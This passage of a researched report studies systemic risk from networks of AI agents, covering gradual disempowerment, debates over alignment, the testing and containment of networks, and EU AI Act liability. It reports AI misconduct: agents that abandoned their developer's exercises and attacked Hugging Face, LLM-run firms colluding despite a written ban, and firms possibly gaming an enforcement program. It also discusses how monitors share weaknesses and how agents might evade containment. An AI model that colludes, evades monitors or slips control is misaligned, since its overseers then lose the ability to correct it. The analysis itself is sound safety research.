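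For a long time, people benefit from cheap goods and generous redundancy payments. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims differ from people's, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

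Critch then changed the details of the story, but everyone still dies. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whichever agent performs each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead and a person who wanders off soon rejoins the others. If the economy works like this, correcting or closing one company would change little, because another would take over its part. The stories help explain what robustness would mean, but Critch chose their endings himself, so they aren't evidence that the economy is robust in this way.

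*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable, includes a revised version of the story. It puts this risk under "diffusion of responsibility" because no single group created the harm. It also explains the second premise: automated firms deal with other automated firms because it is quicker.

Amdahl's law applies between firms as well as inside them. Suppose a builder needs quotations from five suppliers, one after another, and each takes a day when a person handles it. If four of them automate and answer in a minute, the wait falls from five days to just over one, almost all of it for the fifth supplier. Replacing that supplier with an automated one cuts the wait to five minutes. The last human-run supplier therefore faces the most pressure, at least where speed matters, which it may not to a builder who has to wait a week for concrete to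 set.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that does not depend on a self-contained web of companies. They argue that people influence the economy, culture and governments explicitly, through choices such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because these institutions cannot function without people's work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. If AI did the work instead, that reason would weaken, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

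Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but their argument for relative disempowerment does not depend on it.

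All three works assume AI that can do nearly every job. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such AI with earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving and left other work for people to move into. Narrow systems would have the same effect as general ones only if together they could do almost every job. If they could do everything at a port except repair the cranes, the crane mechanics would have a lot of bargaining power.

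*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while important jobs still needed people, the loss of influence could stop too.

Work from the same year also suggests that smaller losses need much less capable AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if the repair shop, the insurer and the pricing company described earlier push up one another's prices until a homeowner cannot afford to mend a roof, the homeowner has lost some control. But Chin and colleagues argue that people can also keep control of what they care about without directly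 controlling the AI systems involved. Today's narrow systems could plausibly cause a loss like the homeowner's, but a permanent loss across the whole economy would probably need the far more general AI in Critch's stories.

### Customers and owners

One reply is that people still buy the final products and own the firms. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output and that about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. Even if making a loaf of bread involved a thousand deals between machines, the people who eat bread would still determine how much of it gets made. The third premise therefore doesn't follow from the first two. It also requires customers to run out of money or owners to lose the ability to direct their firms.

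Customers could run out of money if wages fell far enough. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Automation doubles the total to 200 but cuts the workers' share to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 20, a third of their former income, and owners receive 180. The workers have lost a serious amount of influence, but they have lost it to other people, and redistribution could reverse much of the loss.

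*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread AI use to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

It is less clear whether owners would keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital does not protect anyone's power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy was powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the aristocrats lost power to other people, the example doesn't show that machines would displace owners.

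### Whether AI that obeys its owners would solve the problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged Critch's stories in a long exchange of comments. In their debate, an AI system counted as aligned with its owner if it tried to do what the owner wanted. Christiano accepted that a firm run by aligned AI would automate fully and trade with other automated firms, but he argued that it would pass the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as the shareholders wished. If the whole economy were heading for disaster, the firm's automated chief executive would warn the board and help it negotiate with other firms. Christiano therefore saw the stories as a standard example of misalignment, in which a system keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

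Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the automated chief executive consults the board regularly. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to proceed without them, even after it warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like all firms to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may get in the way. Every board gets less of what it wanted, even though the automated chief executives followed their instructions.

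Christiano also thought that competition would punish concern for people only very slowly. He estimated that if owners on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one owner reinvests 95 per cent, that owner's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. A simple model gives a smaller loss. If the economy grows by a factor *G*, and the owner's wealth grows at a fraction *f* of the average rate, the owner keeps

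*G*<sup>*f* − 1</sup>

of the original share. With *f* = 95/99, this is 69 per cent. The same formula applies to a firm that grows more slowly because people check its decisions.

| Growth rate compared with the average | Share kept after 10-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 91% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 40% |
| 50% | 32% | 1% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much growth a firm gives up by keeping people in control. Christiano thought it was extremely little. Critch agreed that firms would give up very little in the long run by supporting people, but he expected firms that ignored human values to have a much larger advantage early on. Neither had measured the effect on growth. The model leaves out taxes, which would slow the change, and war or theft, which could make it sudden.

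Critch gave another reason to expect a large advantage, which is that parts of rival societies that care only about production might cooperate with one another more easily than the societies themselves, because their aim is simpler. Christiano asked why they would, since a US manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor for free would lose money, and competition should eliminate this behavior. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. That is plausible, but both firms could do this and still serve their owners.

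Christiano's reading fits the original stories better. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were "large and opaque networks of parameters" shaped by early training, which sounds like misaligned software. But Christiano's objection helps only if developers can build aligned systems and if owners can keep them aligned without slowing them down much. The first condition is not guaranteed, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had abandoned the exercises their developer gave them.

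### What governments could do

Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the exchange, doubted the fourth premise. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. In 2021 the United States produced over $20 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These countries could accept a considerable cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman expected these governments to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them of a catastrophe.

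Critch put the chance of a fatal race between two or more cultures this century at 10 per cent or more. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result. Both numbers are personal judgements, and neither comes from a model that others could check.

Shulman's reply works best when the danger is obvious. In the gradual scenarios, each step makes goods cheaper, and a government that intervened early would be asking voters to give up something valuable to prevent a harm they could not yet see.

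Taxing AI firms and paying the money to citizens would make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also make people more dependent on the state and the state less dependent on them. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to bargain with taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which may be a reason to strengthen institutions before AI provides most of a government's income.

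Kulveit and colleagues support taxes on AI revenue, along with rules that require human oversight or limit what AI systems can own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to avoid it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument about bargaining power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Machines that imitate people can replace them, so workers lose the power to demand a share of the gains. Workers keep that power if machines instead let them do new things, because they remain indispensable. In the trap, most people depend on whoever controls the technology and cannot improve their position.

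Brynjolfsson argued that businesses, engineers and governments have too much incentive to pursue automation compared with augmentation, though he did not oppose all automation. US taxes, for example, fall more heavily on labour than on capital. He also thought that copying existing work was too modest a goal. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their jobs, they would have had a lot of leisure and unlimited clay pots, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes.

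His proposal depends on telling augmentation from replacement. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that a technology that automates some people's work can augment others. Satellite navigation made London taxi drivers' memorised maps of the city less valuable and let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. In the freezer claim, the document parser might replace a data-entry clerk and give a fraud investigator more time for difficult cases. A tax on replacement would have to classify the parser as both. The parser's role could also change over time, as the computer's did in advanced chess.

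Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction as an unsolved research question. The next-user test avoids some of the difficulty because it applies to one handover at a time. It would show whether the investigator still decides anything, but not whether the clerk found another job.

### Why approval may not preserve influence

Requiring a person to approve each decision gives people little control if they have to keep up with the network's speed. Suppose an insurer's network produces 10,000 decisions a day and one employee has to approve them all. In an eight-hour day, that employee has 2.9 seconds for each, a little over twice the average time reported for the Cigna doctors. Spending two minutes on each would take 42 employees, and the insurer would lose much of the saving that led it to automate.

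More time would not be enough if the employee saw only what the earlier components passed on. Chin and colleagues describe control as a repeating cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. An employee who gets a five-line summary can intervene by refusing the payment, but relies on the summary to know what is happening. If the summary leaves out the neighbour who saved half the food, nothing on the screen suggests a reason to refuse.

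Correlated errors make this worse. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents all fail in the same way, the person monitoring them sees confident agreement. The employee might reasonably approve a claim faster because the fraud model, summariser and auditor all accepted it, even though two of them run on the same language model and made the same mistake.

People also follow wrong suggestions when they have the original evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 main cases.

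| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. But they were trained for exactly this task and could examine every image themselves, unlike most people who approve a network's decisions. Experience helped a good deal, so human approval is likely to be more useful when a firm reserves it for a few important decisions and assigns those to experts.

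### Observations that would help settle the question

Figures on how much work people delegate to AI are weak evidence for or against a loss of influence, because they do not measure who can still change the result. Wages can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks and then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages over the next few years would fit both this model and the view that AI will keep making workers more valuable.

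A better test would compare similar firms in the same industry, some of which give people enough time and information to overrule AI decisions. If those firms grew almost as fast as their competitors for many years, the first and fourth premises would look much weaker. If they kept shrinking, or abandoned their checks under investor pressure, Critch's account of the boards would look more realistic.

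Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These measures would be more informative if researchers also recorded what happened when owners changed their minds. Suppose a board told its automated purchasing system to drop a supplier, even though this would reduce profit. If the system did so within a day and the company carried on, the board would still be in charge, no matter how many purchases the system had made without its review. If the board found that every alternative supplier depended on the one it wanted to drop, its formal authority would give it much less control.

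The second and third premises would gain support if a growing share of output went to automated firms that supplied only one another, and none of it eventually reached a household, government or owner who wanted it. Rapid construction of data centres would not be evidence of this by itself, because their owners expect people to pay for what the centres produce. The comparison with oil states would be much weaker if countries that came to rely on taxes from AI companies kept expanding schools and holding elections that changed who governed.

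## How a network can be tested, monitored and contained

People cannot control a network without some idea of what it will do, and testing each component separately is not enough to find out. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. With *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 components form 1,225 pairs. If order matters, there are 2,450, and if each component also comes in three versions, there are 22,050. Some faults appear only when three components interact, and 50 components form 19,600 groups of three. Testing every possible group of any size, at one per second, would take about 36 million years.

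Most groups of components in a network never interact. A fixed chain of 50 components has only 49 handovers, and its owner can test each one. But these tests could miss a fault that only matters several steps later, such as a parser dropping a date that only an auditor needs. Running the whole chain would reveal that fault, but rare faults take many runs to find. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and only for the versions tested. In an open network, nobody has a full list of the components, so nobody can be sure of testing every handover.

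### Contracts between components

Software engineers can reduce the number of tests with assume-guarantee contracts. A component's contract contains an assumption *A* about its input and a guarantee *G* about its output. If the input satisfies *A*, the output must satisfy *G*. The contract promises nothing about other inputs. The first component fits the second if its guarantee ensures what the second assumes:

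*G*<sub>1</sub> ⇒ *A*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the parser and payment agent in the freezer claim have these contracts:

- Parser: if the photograph shows the whole receipt legibly, the output is the total including tax, correct to within $1.
- Payment agent: if the total includes tax and is correct to within $1, the payment is within $1 of what the policy owes.

The parser's guarantee matches the payment agent's assumption, so if both components meet their contracts, a legible photograph leads to a payment within $1 of the right amount. Nobody has to test the pair to establish this. If the payment agent had assumed a total without tax, as in the earlier example where it paid $121 instead of $110, comparing the contracts would have revealed the mismatch. A chain of 50 components needs 50 component tests and 49 comparisons.

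Contracts can also reveal a dangerous loop. In the case of the two Amazon booksellers, profnath could guarantee a price of at most 0.9983*P* if bordeebook charged at most *P*, and bordeebook could guarantee a price of at most 1.270589 times profnath's. One round of repricing raises the limit from *P* to about 1.268*P*, so no fixed limit satisfies both contracts.

Learned components sometimes break their guarantees. If each of 50 components breaks its guarantee in at most 1 per cent of runs, the contracts ensure only that at least half of all runs have no broken guarantees. This is because the chance that at least one component breaks its guarantee is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. The 1 per cent figure also comes from test inputs, which may differ from what the previous component sends.

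The method works less well when nobody can specify the properties exactly. Even "legibly" is hard to specify, because a parser may misread a photograph that looks clear to a person. The insurer wants a guarantee that the five-line summary includes every fact that could change the payment, but nobody can list those facts in advance. It is easy to check that the summary has five lines and a policy number, but a summary could pass that check and still leave out the neighbour who saved half the food.

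Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an AI judge to decide whether a complex output meets its contract. The contract is then only as reliable as the judge. Contracts work better for systems with narrow capabilities. A fraud-detection model, for example, can only return a number, while a general model in a narrow role can return almost any text.

### Slack between components

Designers can also limit the damage from faults that their tests miss. Perrow distinguished tightly coupled systems, in which each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time or room to intervene, from loosely coupled systems, which have some slack. The network that handles the freezer claim is tightly coupled if the payment agent transfers money as soon as it receives a summary. If payments wait in a queue until evening, the insurer has time to notice that the average payment has doubled since the morning.

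A rate limit restricts how fast a component can act. If a payment agent can make at most 200 payments an hour, averaging $250 each, a fault that takes two hours to notice can cost at most about $100,000.

Rate limits can also keep a network working. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for agents that share one language-model service. When ten or more simulated agents sent requests without coordination, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed, because an agent stopped for good at the first error it could not recover from. When the scheduler queued their requests to stay within the service's limits, 0 to 18 per cent failed, although the work took longer. The service was also simulated, so failure rates in real use may differ.

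Slack can be unsafe. Uber delayed braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, but the delay used up almost all the time left before the collision.

Perrow's theory also implies a trade-off. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, decentralising a system loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, while centralising it does the reverse. High reliability theory, which developed from studies of organisations that avoid major accidents for long periods, is more optimistic. These organisations let operators make decisions locally but share a strong commitment to safety, train constantly and keep backups. A good safety record can still make people complacent. For example, an insurer may be tempted to drop its evening review after a year without findings.

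### Whether trading halts work

Trading halts, or circuit breakers, are probably the best-studied way to interrupt a fast network. In the United States, a fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close triggers a halt across all share markets, according to Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*. A committee that investigated the 1987 crash proposed the idea as a "time-out" for traders to assess the situation and for buyers to come forward.

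The rules halted the whole market once in 1997 and not again until March 2020, when they did so four times, for 15 minutes each. The law firm Sidley describes how prices recovered slightly after the first of these halts, on 9 March, and then fell further. The same happened on 12 and 16 March. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports that the index lost 7.6 per cent on 9 March and 9.5 per cent on 12 March. The halts did not reverse the falls, but we cannot tell from these figures what would have happened without them.

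*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to estimate the effect of trading halts by comparing changes around the halts with changes in a comparison group. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

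*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, also favours trading halts, though the federation represents the exchanges that run them. Its researchers found that selling pressure eased after halts. This evidence is weaker because halts happen at extreme moments, when conditions might soon have improved anyway.

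Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt begins. China suspended its circuit breakers four days after introducing them in 2016, when many people blamed them for panic selling, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. But in March 2020, US traders tended to hold back just before a halt, according to Global Trading's summary of the federation's research. The effect of a halt therefore seems to depend on its design and on what traders expect.

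A market halt works partly because it gives people time to think and attracts new buyers. A pause in an AI network would help only if a person or another system used the time to find the fault. The pause would also need to cover the right components. In the Flash Crash, each trading firm's pause protected that firm but left the market with fewer buyers.

### Stopping only the affected components

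How far a fault spreads depends on *R*, the average number of further components to which each affected component passes it. If *R* is below 1, one fault affects about 1/(1 − *R*) components in total, including the first. If *R* is above 1, the fault can spread through much of the network. For example, if 20 agents read each agent's output and each reader has a 10 per cent chance of repeating an error, *R* is 2. If the operator divides the network so that only five agents read each output, *R* falls to 0.5 and an error affects two agents on average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a sharp threshold of this kind, which depends on how the operator divides the network and how much the agents differ.

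Once a fault has spread, the operator has to decide what to stop. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested several options on a smart-home service and averaged the results over five runs. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with one corrupted entry. The assistant answered users and sometimes switched a lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began using the schedule.

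| Response to the alert | Faulty lamp commands | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the assistant's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Airlock records which outputs each agent reads. After an alert, it uses this record to find every agent that read the faulty output, then every agent that read those agents' output, and so on. It can pause all of these agents or only withdraw their permission to take certain actions. When it only withdrew permissions, the assistant lost control of the lamp but continued to answer users, and about 33 of its answers still depended on the bad schedule.

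Airlock's instructions to its busiest site sometimes took more than 2 seconds to arrive. That was fast enough in this case, because the first preventable lamp command came 7.6 seconds after the alert, but it would be too slow in a market that moves in milliseconds.

These results come from Airlock's designers. Airlock depends on someone else to raise the alert, and it assumes that every message and action passes through its software and that agents do not try to evade it. A company can arrange this for its own agents but not for an open network. Even a single owner can find it difficult. Zhan and colleagues note that new agents resumed the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face within two days of the experiments being stopped and the shared repository wiped.

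### The four-layer proposal

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for networks of agents. They want the agents to operate in a controlled market, with limited connections to the outside world. The table shows how these layers apply to the freezer claim.

| Layer | Main measures | Possible use in the freezer claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Insulation, registered identities, reputation, deposits, activity records, halts | The payment agent has a registered owner and can transfer money only through a monitored gateway |
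| Baseline agent safety | Resistance to malicious instructions, reliable shutdown, containment of each agent | Stopping the payment agent also stops any agent to which it has delegated work |
| Monitoring and oversight | Risk indicators, independent overseers, deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, tools for investigating failures | An overseer notices a rise in payments and traces it to a new parser |
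| Regulation | Liability, common standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | The insurer pays more to cover an agent with a poor safety record |

Insulation separates the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Complete insulation would give the most protection but remove most of the market's value, because a payment agent, for example, could not pay anyone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a "permeable" market with a few monitored channels, where people check important actions before they take effect. They admit that agents could produce more actions than people have time to check.

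Reputation gives agents a reason to behave well if customers can see the agents' past performance. This works only if an agent's identity is permanent, so the proposal ties every identity to a legally verified owner.

An agent could also pay a deposit that it loses if an independent overseer finds that it behaved maliciously or negligently. In the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), an honest seller of high-quality goods makes $4 on a sale, while one that misdescribes low-quality goods makes $6. With a deposit of $8, the dishonest seller loses $2 overall if a buyer successfully challenges the sale. If the probability of this is *c*, the dishonest seller's expected profit is 6 − 8*c* dollars. Honesty is more profitable only if *c* is above one quarter, so even a deposit larger than the dishonest profit works only if there is a fairly effective way to catch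 misdescriptions.

Audit trails record what each agent did and which information it used, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They help investigators find the source of a failure and let operators halt agents selectively. They are harder to complete when the agents belong to different companies. Under A2A, for example, the insurer's agent does not see which tools or further agents the assessor's agent used.

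If safety checks make an agent slower or more expensive, customers may prefer one without them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let safer agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate beforehand. Sharing more information does not always help. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), simulated firms that saw more of their competitors' prices competed more aggressively, which accelerated a race to the bottom, so overseers may need to see information that competitors should not.

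### Trials of these measures

Simulated markets provide some evidence on penalties and monitoring. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms run by language models decided how much of each of two goods to produce. The firms could not message each other, but they could collude by each leaving one good to the other. The researchers measured collusion partly by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares for each good. The result is 0.5 if the firms share a market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it.

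Without any rules, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban to the firms' instructions only reduced this to 44 per cent, and one model colluded more on average with the ban than without it. In another 90 runs, an ordinary program monitored the market, kept a permanent log, and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. Severe collusion fell to under 6 per cent. The fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to all of it.

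Enforcement clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but the program penalised the same market patterns that the researchers later used to measure collusion. The firms may therefore have achieved part of the improvement by learning to satisfy the program. Their combined profits also fell by 16 per cent, though the fines account for some of this. A market with more firms, or firms that could talk to one another, would be a harder test.

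*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested several measures in a simulation of mostly rule-based agents. A market with strict rules had 40 per cent less total welfare than one without rules, and its interactions were no less harmful. The two markets also had different agents and payoffs, so this comparison is unreliable. A better test changed only the circuit breaker, which froze an agent when the average estimated harmfulness of its interactions passed a threshold.

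| Threshold for freezing an agent | Average harmfulness (0 to 1) | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting did worst on both measures, perhaps because it also froze agents that did little harm. Welfare was about a quarter lower under the setting that was best for safety than under the loosest one.

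In the simulation, auditing half of all interactions instead of none had almost no effect on harmfulness. Taxing transactions reduced welfare without making them safer. But most of the agents could not change their behaviour in response to a penalty, so the results are better evidence of the drawbacks of audits and taxes than of whether they deter harmful behaviour.

Operators of the first live agent marketplaces already combine tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals, according to *The Market Is the Reward* (2026). In the paper's simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules, which supports testing the rules as well as the agents.

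### Monitoring for collective capability

Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to look for signs that a network is becoming more capable than its members. One sign would be a sudden jump in the difficulty of the problems that groups of agents can solve, especially if those groups were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Another would be an increase in how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They think overseers may need to track such trends as well as watch for thresholds if general capability develops gradually.

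The stable, closely connected groups mentioned earlier are weak evidence by themselves, because a parser and a fraud model may exchange thousands of messages a day without becoming more capable. An overseer would still need to compare the group's results with its best member's. Recognising what a signal means can be harder than detecting it. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents' communication before the attack on Hugging Face, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued.

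Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose a broader warning sign, the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon. This is the boundary beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even if each model is aligned. They expect its position to depend on how the agents are connected, how hard their reasoning is to follow, and how far their objectives have diverged. They suggest four indicators.

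| Indicator | Definition | Can researchers measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contagion velocity | Time for an error to reach half the agents | Yes, by planting an error in a test network |
| Misalignment diffusion | Share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour | Yes, once they have defined the behaviour |
| Intent-opacity rate | Share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs | Partly, because someone must judge each explanation |
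| Goal drift | Difference between the original objectives and later behaviour | Not without a scale, which the paper does not give |

The framework therefore gives researchers four indicators to measure, but it has no threshold for any of them and no formula for combining them. Nobody can use it to locate the horizon or to decide whether a particular network is safe. Bisconti and colleagues called their classification of risks "conceptual and preliminary" and planned experiments to test it. The market trial in *Institutional AI*, by an overlapping group of researchers, measured collusion but none of the four indicators. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) applies the horizon to finance without any measurements.

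*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a small number of agents usually generated most of the risk in its simulations. If overseers could identify those agents before something went wrong, they might be able to monitor the others less closely.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Several layers of protection work best if they fail in different situations. Suppose each of four safeguards misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all four miss the same action only once in 10,000. But if all four depend on the same language model, and 2 per cent of harmful actions fool it, at least 2 per cent get through, which is at least 200 times as many. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect their layers to be robust if the failures are largely uncorrelated.

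That assumption is doubtful when AI systems monitor other AI systems. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervising models may have the same biases as the agents they supervise, and recommend using different kinds of oversight. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that using different models does not remove every shared risk. A large storm, for example, could overload every insurer's claims network on the same day, whichever models the insurers use.

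An independent source of information may be more useful than another model's opinion. In a small test in *OrchestraBench* (2026), a language model that directed work between agents corrected 83 per cent of hidden faults. The researchers attribute most of this success to having given the model the correct value from an earlier step. A real network would need to get that value from a trustworthy source, such as the insurer's original policy record.

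Some useful safeguards do not need AI. For example, the bank's software could block any payment over $500. This limit cannot recognise a false claim, but it still applies when every model in the chain has misread the receipt.

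## Who is responsible in law for a combination of AI systems

When a network harms someone despite its safeguards, courts and regulators have to decide which company is legally responsible. This is difficult if every component met its specification.

Suppose an EU lender buys three models from three suppliers and connects them itself. A document parser reads payslips, a scoring model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and a general language model in a narrow role applies the lender's rules and writes the decision letter. An agency worker who takes home €1,200 every two weeks applies for a €10,000 loan.

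| Component | Specification | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parser | Report the take-home pay on the latest payslip | Reported €1,200 |
| Scoring model | Estimate the risk of default from monthly income and other data | Took €1,200 as her monthly income and estimated a risk of 9% |
| Language model | Refuse if the risk is above 5%, and give the reason | Refused, citing low income |

She actually earns €2,600 a month (26 payments of €1,200, divided by 12). She borrows the money elsewhere for three years at 15 per cent interest instead of the lender's 6 per cent, which costs her about €1,500 more. All three suppliers can show that their models worked as specified, because the fault lies in the connection between the parser and the scoring model.

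### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers make the problem worse, because groups of people build them, often with parts from other organisations. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has since changed again. A software company used to assemble parts into a finished product, but many parts are now services that suppliers run on their own computers and continue to control.

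In what has been called an algorithmic supply chain, data flows link several organisations that together produce an AI system's output. The members of the chain can change from one case to the next. For example, if the lender sent only blurred payslip photos to a second parser, the companies involved in a decision would depend on whether the applicant's photo was blurred.

Each company also has what Cobbe and colleagues call an accountability horizon. It usually knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but little about anyone further away. The parser's supplier may not know that its figures affect loans, and the lender may not know that the parser runs on a fourth company's model. A proper risk assessment requires knowing how a system was built and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

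Unequal bargaining power makes this worse. A customer may depend on a large AI provider for its whole business, but the provider barely depends on any one customer, so it can offer standard contracts that disclaim liability and let it change the service at will. Most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that some entity has the power to control the system, according to a review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

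In the loan example, the lender did have that power. It chose all three models and could have noticed the mismatch by comparing two specifications. Its legal position would be much better if the parser had originally reported monthly income and the supplier had changed this in an update without telling anyone.

### How the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The parser, the scoring model and the language model each fit this definition, and so does the whole chain. The Act has no rule for deciding whether the chain is one system or several, so that depends largely on what a company sells or puts into use under its own name, and for what purpose.

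This also determines who the provider is, and providers have most of the duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into use, including in-house, under its own name. The lender is therefore probably both the provider of the whole chain and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a vendor had sold the lender the complete chain under the vendor's name, the vendor would be the provider.

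The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the whole chain is a high-risk system. The parser alone may not be, because the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its introductory notes give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the parser does. The scoring model cannot use the exemption because it profiles people. Such exemptions are reasonable when mistakes in a narrow task are unlikely to matter much, but here a correct figure from a narrow system led to the refusal.

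The lender's duties therefore depend on whether the chain counts as one system or several. If it is one system, the lender has to manage the risks of the whole chain, including the handover from the parser. If the scoring model is a separate product with its own provider, the lender may have only a deployer's duties for it. These include ensuring that input data under the lender's control is relevant to the system's purpose. That duty arguably covers the pay figure, but it is much weaker than a duty to test the whole chain.

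Under Article 25, another company in the chain takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that uses a general language model to decide on loans could become a provider, even if the model's maker never intended that use. The maker must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

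The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A good agreement would have stated whether the parser's figure was monthly. But the article does not make the parser's supplier responsible for the lender's decisions.

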